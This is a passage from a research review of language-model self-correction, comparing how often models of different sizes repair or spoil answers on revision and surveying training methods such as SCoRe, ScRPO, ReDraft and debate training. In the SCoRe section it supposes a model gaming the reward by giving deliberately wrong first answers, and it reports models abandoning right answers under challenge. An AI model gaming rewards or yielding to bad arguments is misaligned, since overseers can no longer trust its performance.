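The strongest evidence that more capable models correct themselves better concerns how often they change right answers to wrong ones. Chen and colleagues compared Qwen3.5 models of four sizes on the same three tests, separating real changes of answer from cases where revision only made an answer readable. The two smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, changed a median of 11.5 percent of their readable answers, compared with 0.5 percent for the models with 4 and 9 billion. The odds of a change from right to wrong were about 21 times as high for the two smallest models as for the two larger ones.

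That ratio is less certain than it looks because it comes from only four models. Four models can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so a test that counts each model as one observation can't give a *p*-value below 1/3, which is the value the researchers report. The larger models also kept their right answers by changing almost nothing, so they fixed very few of their wrong ones.

Zhang's results for 29 open-weight models include two families at several sizes. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after one revision. The DeepSeek-R1 models in the table are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on text from its reasoning model R1. In Corr2Cause, a model must judge whether a causal claim follows from a set of stated correlations.

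| Model | BoolQ | GSM8K | Corr2Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −8.5 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −6.0 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −0.7 | −0.8 | +2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | −3.0 | +5.5 | +11.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | −0.1 | +6.5 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B | −0.8 | +3.1 | +0.2 |

On BoolQ, the loss from revision shrinks steadily as the Qwen2.5 models get larger and disappears at 72 billion parameters. The DeepSeek family shows no such trend. Its smallest model gained the most on Corr2Cause, where it began at 66.6 percent and the other two models began at about 81 percent.

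The GSM8K figures for Qwen2.5 deserve little weight. The 7-billion-parameter model scored only 21.7 percent on its first attempt, but Mirzaei measured 88.7 percent for a Qwen2.5 model of the same size on a sample of the same test. Zhang also used different prompts and answer rules in different settings, so comparisons between model families are rough.

Large models can also lose accuracy when they revise their answers. Devstral 2, the largest model in the study at 123 billion parameters, fell from 91.4 to 30.5 percent on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Guessing would get about half of them right, so a score that low suggests that the revised answers were often unreadable or systematically reversed.

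### Repair rates for five models

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* allows a closer comparison because it reports all four outcomes for each of its five models. It reports them as shares of all questions, which makes a model with few errors look like a poor corrector. The conditional rates below are not in the paper and were calculated by dividing repairs by wrong first answers, and harmful changes by right first answers. Both sets of questions are from BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

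| Model | Open answers: start | *b* | *h* | Change (points) | Multiple choice: start | *b* | *h* | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17.0% | 15.3% | 24.1% | +8.6 | 27.8% | 11.8% | 35.1% | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.8% | 13.9% | 23.6% | +3.2 | 35.0% | 19.6% | 37.9% | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.3% | 21.8% | 6.8% | +11.7 | 39.0% | 11.5% | 8.3% | +3.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38.2% | 23.9% | 25.1% | +5.2 | 42.0% | 26.7% | 23.2% | +5.8 |
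| Gemini Pro | 80.9% | 9.4% | 0.5% | +1.4 | 84.0% | 25.0% | 3.5% | +1.1 |

On the open-answer questions, Gemini Pro, by far the most accurate model, corrected the smallest share of its errors. It also changed only about one in 200 of its right answers to a wrong one. But on the multiple-choice questions it corrected a quarter of its errors, and only Flash Lite corrected a larger share. That share is probably based on about 60 wrong answers, so it could easily be off by several percentage points.

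On the expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers used an older Gemini Pro model, which repaired 16.0 percent of its errors. The other models repaired between 9.9 and 18.6 percent. On the satisfiability problems, the repair rate closely tracked starting accuracy, rising from 49.7 percent for Mistral to 100 percent for Gemini Pro, which had only about seven errors to repair. Answers to these problems are easy to check, so once a model has noticed an error, its chance of repairing it should be close to its chance of solving a new problem. The more capable models may therefore have repaired more errors only because they solve more problems.

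Gemini Pro's harmful rate was the lowest, or tied for the lowest, on all four tests. Higher accuracy also explains part of this. A model that ignored its first answer, solved the problem again and always submitted the new result would lose a right answer whenever its second attempt failed. A more accurate model would fail less often, even without reflecting on its first answer. The other four models show the reverse on Humanity's Last Exam. They began at 9.5 to 16.5 percent accuracy, so many of their right answers were probably lucky guesses, and they lost 52 to 77 percent of their right answers on revision.

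The number of points a model gains by revising mostly reflects how many errors it had to begin with, so it is a poor measure of the model's skill at correcting them. On the open-answer questions, DeepSeek gained 11.7 points and Gemini Pro gained 1.4. If Gemini Pro had revised with DeepSeek's rates, its score would have fallen by 1.3 points, because a harmful rate of 6.8 percent takes many points from a model with so many right answers. With Gemini Pro's rates, DeepSeek would still have gained 5.9 points.

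### The error depth hypothesis

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Yin Li, January 2026) argues that weaker models correct more of their errors than stronger ones. Li selected 500 of the longer and more complex GSM8K problems, collected each model's wrong solutions, and asked the model to check every step and fix any mistakes. In a separate prompt, Li asked whether the solution was right. In the "own hint" condition, the model first named one step as wrong. In the last condition, the model could check its work and solve the problem again up to three times.

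| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Recognized as wrong | 17 of 30 | 137 of 168 | 15 of 148 |
| Corrected, one round | 5 of 30 (16.7%) | 45 of 168 (26.8%) | 43 of 148 (29.1%) |
| Corrected with own hint | 8 of 30 (26.7%) | 26 of 168 (15.5%) | 19 of 148 (12.8%) |
| Corrected, up to three rounds | 6 of 30 (20.0%) | 114 of 168 (67.9%) | 90 of 148 (60.8%) |

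Li calls the third row the "accuracy-correction paradox" and explains it with the error depth hypothesis. In this hypothesis, a weaker model makes many shallow errors, such as slips in arithmetic, which it can fix by recalculating. A stronger model avoids most of those, so its remaining errors are deeper, such as misreading what a problem asks. If it repeats the misreading when it checks its work, it will reach the same answer.

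The one-round result is weak evidence for this because the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap heavily. They run from 6 to 35 percent for DeepSeek, 20 to 34 for GPT-3.5 and 22 to 37 for Claude. At the average correction rate of the other two models, DeepSeek would have fixed about eight problems instead of five.

With three rounds, the gap is much too large to be chance. But Li describes those rounds as solving the problem again, and the experiment has no resampling control. GPT-3.5 solves two-thirds of such problems on its first attempt, so it may well solve many of the rest given several more attempts.

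The evidence on types of error is also weak. Each model classified its own mistakes, and a model that misunderstood a problem may not recognize that it did. By these labels, 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors were in calculation, compared with 37 percent of Claude's and 22 percent of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's three percentages (44, 33 and 22) can't describe all 30 of its errors, because no whole number out of 30 rounds to 44 or 22 percent, but they do fit four, three and two errors out of nine.

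If calculation errors are easier to correct, GPT-3.5 should have corrected a larger share of its errors than Claude, but it corrected a slightly smaller share. The paper doesn't compare how often models correct each type of error, which would test the explanation directly.

Claude's results also show that a model can correct errors it hasn't flagged. Claude flagged only 15 of its wrong solutions but corrected 43 of them. Under the earlier equation *b* = *dr*, the repair rate can never exceed the share of errors flagged, because the equation assumes that a model changes only the answers it flags. When asked to check every step, Claude apparently re-solved some problems without first deciding that its answer was wrong.

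According to the paper's text, hints hurt all three models, but in its table DeepSeek improved from 5 corrections to 8 with hints. This fits the idea that a stronger model writes better hints, but a difference of three problems is too small to establish it. Li also did not check whether the hints identified the right step.

The most serious gap is that Li tested revision only on wrong answers, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the models it would have helped overall. DeepSeek's 5 repairs would raise its score by one point, but that gain would disappear if revision also made just over 1 percent of its 470 right answers wrong. GPT-3.5's 45 repairs would add 9 points, which it would lose if revision spoiled 13.6 percent of its right answers. All three models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and the test consists of school arithmetic.

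### Why skill may not show in the repair rate

The error depth hypothesis can still be partly right, because a simple selection effect would produce much the same pattern. Suppose a test has 80 ordinary questions and 20 hard ones, and each model gets a second, independent attempt at every question it missed.

| | Right on ordinary questions | Right on hard questions | Wrong at first | Repaired | Share repaired |
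|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 70% | 0% | 44 | 16.8 | 38% |
| Strong model | 95% | 10% | 22 | 5.6 | 25% |

The strong model is better at both kinds of question, yet it corrects a smaller share of its errors. The weak model's errors are mostly on ordinary questions, which it usually gets right on another try, while the strong model's are mostly on hard questions. This difference is enough to explain the lower correction rate, even if both models make the same kinds of mistake. At 94 percent accuracy, some of the remaining "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key, which no model can correct.

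A fair comparison of skill would therefore give both models the same errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues came close to this by using planted errors. Without feedback, Gemini 3 Flash fixed far more of them than Qwen3-8B did. Von Recum and colleagues likewise found that a larger reasoning model recovered from planted wrong steps far more often than a small one. These results support the claim that more capable models correct themselves more, but neither experiment used the models' own mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the errors planted in the first experiment, which may have made them easier for it to fix.

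Errors that a model can't fix unaided also seem harder for it to recognize. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash choose the better of two revisions by Qwen3-8B, only one of which had removed the planted error. Gemini chose correctly 87.7 percent of the time when it could fix the error unaided, and 72.2 percent when it had needed feedback. So a capable model may neither notice nor fix the errors it still makes.

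Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found this pattern in a much larger set of models. They had models judge solutions as right or wrong, and compared what happened when a model judged its own solutions, those of its family, and those of other families. Their main measure was

verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are right − solver's accuracy.

This measure estimates how much accuracy would rise if software kept asking for new solutions until the judge accepted one. It also depends on the solver's starting accuracy. A judge that accepts 95 percent of right solutions and 60 percent of wrong ones adds 11.4 points for a solver at 40 percent accuracy, but only 6.4 points for one at 80 percent.

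Across 21 models and nine tests, models gained least from judging their own solutions, and the more accurate models gained no more than the others. Having fewer errors to correct can't fully explain this, because the more accurate models were also more likely to accept their own wrong solutions. That rate counts only wrong solutions, so it doesn't depend directly on how many there are. The more accurate models were slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other model families.

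Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models gain little because they have already checked their work while writing the first answer. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96 percent of first answers from Qwen3 models and 73 percent from DeepSeek models, but in only 1 to 2 percent from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If a model corrects an error before it submits an answer, the correction raises its starting accuracy and is not counted in *b*. A study that measures only the second answer will then miss some of the model's ability to correct itself.

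It is uncertain how much models correct themselves during their first answer, because a phrase like "let me check" doesn't show that anything changed. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined the reflections in reasoning models' working and found that most of them left the candidate answer unchanged. High counts of such phrases therefore overstate how much correction takes place.

The most capable models may also gain little because they have little room to improve. In Tao and colleagues' rationale test, DeepSeek-R1 started at 94.8 percent, so it could have gained at most 5.2 points. Chen and colleagues estimated the room for improvement in models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They calculated how much a perfect chooser between the first and revised answers would gain over the better of two simple policies, always revising and never revising. Even at the upper end of the uncertainty range, the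 gain was no more than 3.6 points on any test. That limit applies only to the revisions these models wrote, and a better reviser could have corrected more errors.

### Whether weaker models depend on outside help

Weaker models usually gain more points from outside help, as they did when they debated stronger models. If weaker models depended on that help, they would correct their answers with it but not alone, while more capable models would correct their own answers without it. Few experiments test both self-correction and external correction on models of different ability.

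Don-Yehiya and colleagues come closest, and they conclude that smaller models benefit far more from feedback. Qwen3-8B did gain more points than Gemini 3 Flash, because it had more left to fix. But feedback led it to fix no larger a share of the planted errors it had left unfixed without feedback. On complaints from real conversations, where the scoring was less reliable, feedback led Gemini to resolve about 63 percent of what it had otherwise left unresolved, and Qwen only 36 percent. Neither comparison suggests that the smaller model used feedback better.

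Some models are too weak to benefit from either self-correction or external correction. *FinLFQA* (2025), which tests long answers to financial questions, reports that every model tested did worse after revising from its own feedback. With feedback from Llama-3.3-70B, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters improved, but one with 1 billion didn't. The smallest models in *RefineBench* also gained the least from being told which criteria they had missed.

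The clearest evidence that a model needs ability to use help comes from a study of image puzzles. In *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL models their own failed attempts at reading a clock or reassembling a photograph cut into four tiles, along with a worked answer by GPT-5.5. The models had to repair each attempt with as few changes as possible, and an automatic checker accepted or rejected the result.

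| Model size | Clock: repairs accepted | Photograph: repairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 7B | 17.2% | 18.8% |
| 32B | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The researchers observe that this short prompt worked well on larger models and poorly on smaller ones, and they conclude that the ability to revise improves with scale. Every model was shown an expert's solution, so the experiment measures external correction and does not prove that larger models are better at self-correction. The larger models could use a correct answer to a puzzle they almost never solved themselves. Without the expert's solution, even the 72-billion-parameter model read only 0.9 percent of the clocks correctly on its first attempt.

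High acceptance doesn't prove that the models understood the correction, since they could copy the final answer. The 3-billion-parameter model usually returned its original clock reading unchanged. When a longer prompt stated the correct answer separately and gave detailed editing rules, the same model acceptably repaired 56.8 percent of its failed answers on clocks and 92.3 percent of those on photographs. A weak model may therefore need more explicit help, which is a narrower kind of dependence than the common belief suggests.

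Capable models can also benefit from a weaker model's criticism. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) used a model that solved 40 percent of the problems from two years of the AIME mathematics competition to criticize one that solved 71.67 percent. The stronger model's score rose to 75 percent, a gain of about two problems out of 60, so the result shows at most that a weak critic can sometimes be useful.

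*Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) shows the more usual limit on feedback from a weaker model. On OmniMath, a set of olympiad-level problems, GPT-5 mini scored higher with feedback from GPT-5 than with its own. But GPT-5 mini, which initially solved only 62.5 percent of the problems, was not reliable enough to improve GPT-5. This agrees with the break-even condition for messages, under which an accurate receiver needs a more accurate sender.

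A strong model may therefore have more trouble finding useful help, since few models are accurate enough to provide it. Lu and colleagues' results suggest looking outside the model's own family, because the judges that helped most came from other families, and judges helped less the more their own solutions resembled the solver's.

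## Training a model to correct itself

Unlike a reflection prompt, training changes a model's parameters, so it could teach a model to revise well without help at the time of use. The training itself usually needs help, most often an answer key used to mark each attempt as right or wrong. If the model later revises without the key, that still counts as self-correction.

### Why copying corrections can fail

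The simplest method is to collect wrong answers followed by corrections and train the model to reproduce them, as Tsui did with Llama-3.1-8B. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on mathematics problems with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They built the examples from the model's own output in two ways. In STaR, the model answered and then revised its answer, and they kept the cases where a wrong answer became right. In Pair-SFT, they matched a wrong answer with a separate right answer to the same problem. They also tried adding to each set examples in which a right answer stays right.

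The paper gives repairs and damage as shares of all 500 test problems, which the table converts to *b* and *h*.

| Training | First answer | After revision | *b* | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR, with right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT, with right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

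Every STaR example began with a wrong answer, so the model had no examples of when to leave an answer alone, and it changed over a third of its right answers to wrong ones. Adding such examples reduced these errors but also halved the number of wrong answers it corrected. With Pair-SFT, the same addition stopped both kinds of change. Kumar and colleagues use the term "behavior collapse" for when a model learns to give its best answer first and then change little or nothing.

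The other problem is that the model's errors change during training, so the training examples no longer match them. A model trained on corrected multiplication slips may stop making them but still misread questions, and it has seen no examples of how to fix that. During Pair-SFT training, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers but worse at correcting the answers it was now giving. Similarly, in programming, Pair-SFT raised a model's success at repairing another model's programs from 47.3 to 59.8 percent, but the trained model's score fell from 56.1 to 54.3 percent when it revised its own programs.

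### SCoRe

Reinforcement learning avoids outdated errors because the model keeps producing new attempts, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. But it doesn't prevent collapse, because a model can earn the full reward either by fixing its first answer or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not grow.

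SCoRe has two stages. In the first, training rewards the model only for a correct second answer and penalizes it if its first answers drift from the original model's. The model therefore can't raise its reward much by improving its first answer, and has to learn to make useful changes to it.

In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus for improvement. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward for the second answer is

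*r*₂ + *α*(*r*₂ − *r*₁),

where *α* is a positive constant, ideally above 1. If *α* is 2, changing a wrong answer to a right one earns 3, keeping a right answer earns 1, and spoiling a right answer costs 2. Staying wrong earns nothing.

With this reward, a model might learn to give wrong first answers, because the total reward is 3 for a wrong answer followed by a right one but only 2 for two right answers. There is little sign that this happened. Accuracy on first answers rose from 52.6 to 60.0 percent in mathematics and fell slightly, from 53.7 to 52.4 percent, in programming.

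After training, revision raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 60.0 to 64.4 percent, with *b* at 14.5 percent and *h* at 2.3 percent. In one example, the model had to find the remainder when a product is divided by 7. It reduced the product to 4 × 6 × 8 but incorrectly gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced 8 with 1, since both leave the same remainder when divided by 7, and got 24, which leaves 3.

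Kumar and colleagues report that revision lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward, an improvement of 15.6 points. SCoRe mostly taught the model when to keep its original answer, since 14.4 of those points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 came from correcting more wrong ones.

A developer who has an answer key could also use it for ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers. This training raised the accuracy of first answers to 61.8 percent. SCoRe's revised answers were only 2.6 points better, or 13 problems out of 500, and required generating two answers per problem instead of one. The comparison with voting is more favorable to SCoRe. A vote over 32 independent answers gained 7.4 points, while a vote over 16 answers, each revised once (also 32 in total), gained 10.5.

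In programming, revision raised the score on HumanEval from 52.4 to 64.6 percent. Leaving out the first stage or the bonus roughly halved the gain from revision in mathematics, though each difference is only about ten problems.

Training used answer keys for mathematics and test cases for programs. In use, the model had neither and was told only that there might be an error. The researchers trained and tested only one round of revision, so later rounds may help less.

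### Methods since SCoRe

Reinforcement learning seems to need some existing ability to build on. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that SCoRe's penalty on first answers made training collapse in small models, with the reward falling to zero. Training did not collapse in a Qwen model that had already received supervised training. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) similarly found that models that couldn't already reason well in Korean did not learn to correct wrong solutions in it.

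*S²R* (2025) starts with supervised training on sequences that contain up to three of the model's own failed attempts and end with a correct solution. A check that recognizes the mistake follows each failed attempt. Reinforcement learning then strengthens both the checking and the correcting.

Some methods reward the reflection itself. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025), a checker flags a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection and tries again, and training reinforces the reflection if the retry succeeds. *ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines this with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and makes the above-average ones more likely. The method collects wrong answers to problems that the model solves about one-third to two-thirds of the time. Every five training steps, the model is shown some of these again, told that it failed,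 and asked to write an analysis and a new solution. If the solution is right, training reinforces only the analysis.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests for two models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. DAPO is a refinement of GRPO.

| Model | Before training | Self-check prompt | GRPO | DAPO | Reflect, Retry, Reward | ScRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 58.8% | 59.2% | 62.5% | 63.6% | 61.6% | 64.8% |
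| 7B | 74.6% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 76.7% | 75.6% | 77.8% |

ScRPO beat DAPO by about one point at both model sizes. These are overall scores, so they don't show whether the models revised better or gave better first answers. Li and colleagues also measured how often the models corrected the collected errors. This rate rose from 8.4 to 19.0 percent for the smaller model and from 15.2 to 31.9 percent for the larger. The prompt in that test told the models that they were wrong, so the test measures whether they can fix an error, but not whether they would notice one or keep a right answer. Neither the answer key nor that verdict is available when the models are in use.

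### Correction before the first answer

Reasoning models can revise their work before they answer. Their training usually rewards a correct final answer, so they can learn to revise when it helps. In use, they receive only the question. Tsui found little or no blind spot in such models. Appending "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy on the same planted errors from 56.7 to 90.2 percent, close to the 90.8 percent of the reasoning model R1. R1's training may therefore have mainly taught it to routinely use an ability it already had.

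Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested whether seven models could correct an error partway through a solution. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model changed a detail, such as a decimal place or an operator, and the original model continued from there as if it had written the error itself. In one problem, Eliza's overtime rate was 1.2 times her normal pay of $10 an hour, but the altered text used 1.5. Llama 3.3 identified the error and corrected the rate from $15 to $12.

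| Model | GSM8K, unaltered | GSM8K, with error | MATH-500, unaltered | MATH-500, with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 45.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| QwQ-32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
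| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

Llama and Qwen had no special training in long reasoning, yet they often recovered. The three smallest models seldom did on GSM8K, so the paper's description of self-correction as "robust" fits only the larger ones. Reasoning training didn't always carry over to unfamiliar text. When the altered opening came from another model, QwQ solved 24.0 percent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 46.4 percent for Llama.

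These results seem to conflict with *EDGE-GRPO*, where most models corrected fewer than 5 percent of their wrong answers after a reflection prompt. Models trained on R1's output corrected more, but still fewer than 10 percent. The results probably differ because Silver and colleagues planted errors in problems the models could mostly solve, whereas *EDGE-GRPO* used only problems the models had just failed.

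The same contrast appears within single models. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the working of four reasoning models. On GSM8K, the three DeepSeek models explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6 percent of cases. In 55 to 78 percent of cases, their working reached a wrong conclusion but their final answer was right. Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected the error more often, in 42.7 percent of cases on GSM8K and 81.9 percent on MATH-500.

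The models rarely recovered from their own errors. Phan and colleagues report that they did so on at most 1.9 percent of all questions. Of the questions where the working ended in a wrong conclusion, the models answered 0 to 11 percent correctly, which is still far below the rate for planted errors.

### Whether written reflection changes answers

*First Try Matters* examined the working that eight reasoning models ordinarily produce on five mathematics tests. A language model marked each point where the working reached a possible answer, so the researchers could see whether later reflection changed it. Over 90 percent of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2 percent corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first possible answer made up 17 to 48 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

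The 2 percent figure understates how much reflection helped, because many reflections followed answers that were already right. When software stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at its first possible answer, the model used 30 percent fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7 to 80.9 percent. Continuing to reflect therefore removed about a fifth of the errors, although the software may sometimes have stopped too early.

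The study also doesn't count corrections made before the first possible answer. If a model solving the hall problem writes 422, changes it to 432 and then reaches 395, the study would count its first try as correct.

Training on reflective text helped, but mostly by improving first answers. The researchers trained two models on solutions cut off after either the first or the sixth possible answer, with the same number of tokens in each case. The longer solutions raised accuracy by 4.05 points, of which 3.75 came from better first answers. Training on more examples in which reflection fixed a mistake did not change how often the models fixed their own mistakes. In a model with 7 billion parameters, reinforcement learning likewise improved first answers by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflection by 0.1.

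d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy partway through the working. In over a million solutions by small Qwen and Llama models, these changes appeared in about 6 percent and went with lower accuracy. Models may change strategy more often on hard problems, so this doesn't show that the changes caused the errors. When the researchers instead prompted models to reconsider answers about which they were uncertain, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.4 points. Some of that gain may come from having a second attempt.

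A useful change can also get lost: *AhaPro* (2026) illustrates a case where a model improves its reasoning midway but doesn't keep the improvement.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) identifies failure to notice errors as the main obstacle to self-correction. Four open-weight models seldom flagged their mistakes as they worked, but they moved away from incorrect reasoning when researchers inserted a statement of low confidence. Even with the error located, the models solved fewer than 40 percent of the problems, so better monitoring alone would leave many errors uncorrected.

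### Learning from outside corrections

Training on a model's own attempts gives little guidance on problems it never solves. In GRPO, if every sampled answer is wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that question. *EDGE-GRPO* addresses this by adding outside information during training. After a wrong answer, half of the time the model gets only a reflection prompt. A quarter of the time it also gets the correct answer, and a quarter of the time a reference solution replaces its attempt.

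Compared with a version that used only reflection prompts, this raised accuracy on 1,560 mathematics problems from 45.8 to 48.1 percent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 45.7 to 49.3 percent for one with 7 billion. After training, the models answer without any of this information.

The outside source can also supply criticism. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes Critique-GRPO, a method that trains a model on its first answers and on revisions guided by written critiques. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes SuperCorrect, in which the model learns to prefer a teacher model's corrections.

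ReDraft, Zhang and colleagues' method for image puzzles, has a model repair its failed attempts using GPT-5.5's answer as a reference. It then trains the model to produce the repairs that an automatic checker accepts, showing it only the question. It also trains the model on any attempts that were correct from the start.

Let *z* be the share of questions that the model gets right unaided, and *r* the share of its failures that it can repair with the reference. The share of questions that provide a usable example is then

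*z* + (1 − *z*)*r*.

If *z* is 1 percent and *r* is 56 percent, about 56 percent of questions are usable, compared with 1 percent if the model could learn only from its own successes.

The model can also be trained directly on GPT-5.5's answers, but they are unlike anything it would write, so learning them changes it more. Across three tasks and two model sizes, ReDraft raised accuracy on the new task by an average of 56.9 points and lowered scores on older tasks by 1.5. Direct training on GPT-5.5's answers raised new-task accuracy by 52.9 points but lowered older-task scores by 16.6.

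Small models often couldn't revise their failed attempts from the reference alone, so the researchers had GPT-5.5 edit the attempts instead. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the edited attempts read 85.8 percent of clocks correctly, compared with 76.4 percent after direct training on GPT-5.5's answers.

When the model is in use, it has neither the reference nor the checker. ReDraft uses outside correction to teach the model to answer the question correctly the first time, but the results don't show that the model became better at finding and fixing its own mistakes.

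### Training for debate and disagreement

A model can also train to make better use of other models' messages. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, extended the theory in which debate leaves each agent's belief in the right answer, *p*ₜ, unchanged on average. They added a term for the agent's own judgment of what it reads:

expected value of *p*ₜ₊₁, given *p*ₜ, = *p*ₜ + *kδ*ₜ.

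Here *δ*ₜ is positive if the agent's judgment favors the right answer more than its current belief does, and *k* is a positive number that shrinks as the debate goes on. When *δ*ₜ is positive, debate helps, but by less each round. The agents also become more alike as they read the same messages, which makes a final vote less useful. In the researchers' formula, *N* agents whose answers have correlation *ρ* count as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so five agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7.

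To raise *δ*, they had a model answer each question several times, read two of its own answers, usually the two most common, and then write a new one. During training, they used an answer key to reward both the original answers and the new ones.

They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning (DAPO). The table shows each model's average accuracy on four mathematics tests when five copies of it vote on the answer, before debating and after one round of debate.

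| Model | DAPO: before debate | DAPO: after debate | Debate training: before debate | Debate training: after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% | 52.9% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

Debate had barely helped the two larger models before the new training, but afterward it added 3.5 and 4.9 points. Most of the gain came from three small sets of competition problems. On MATH-500, debate still lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 1.1 points and raised the 8-billion-parameter model's by only 0.2. Voting alone did better than debate when it used many more samples. With 32 samples per competition problem and four per MATH-500 problem, voting gave the 8-billion-parameter model an average of 65.0 percent.

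In use, the agents had no answer key when they read one another's answers. They were all copies of one model, so these results don't show how well the training prepares a model for messages from a stronger or weaker model.

*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* tested how Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B responded when 17 different models challenged their answers to 327 questions. When the original answer was right and the challenger was wrong, Qwen ended on the right answer only 53.3 percent of the time, and Gemma 25.1 percent. Both models usually accepted correct challenges, so their main problem was giving in too easily. SCoRe, which trains a model to revise its answer after a neutral prompt, improved both models' first answers. It apparently doesn't teach a model to resist bad arguments, though, because both still gave up right answers about as often as before.

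The paper's method, Self-Disagreement, directly trains a model to correct itself. The model answers a question, argues against its answer in a separate context, and then judges whether the objection is correct before giving a final answer. Both answers and the judgment are scored against an answer key. The penalty is the same for abandoning a right answer as for rejecting a correct objection, so the model can't do well by always accepting objections or always rejecting them.

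Models trained this way gave up right answers less often than models with other training, by an average of 25.3 percentage points for Qwen and 36.1 for Gemma across eleven strong challengers. The training requires no second model, and using the trained model requires neither a second model nor an answer key. However, the test prompt asked every model to give a verdict on the challenge before its final answer, and Self-Disagreement had trained its models to do this.
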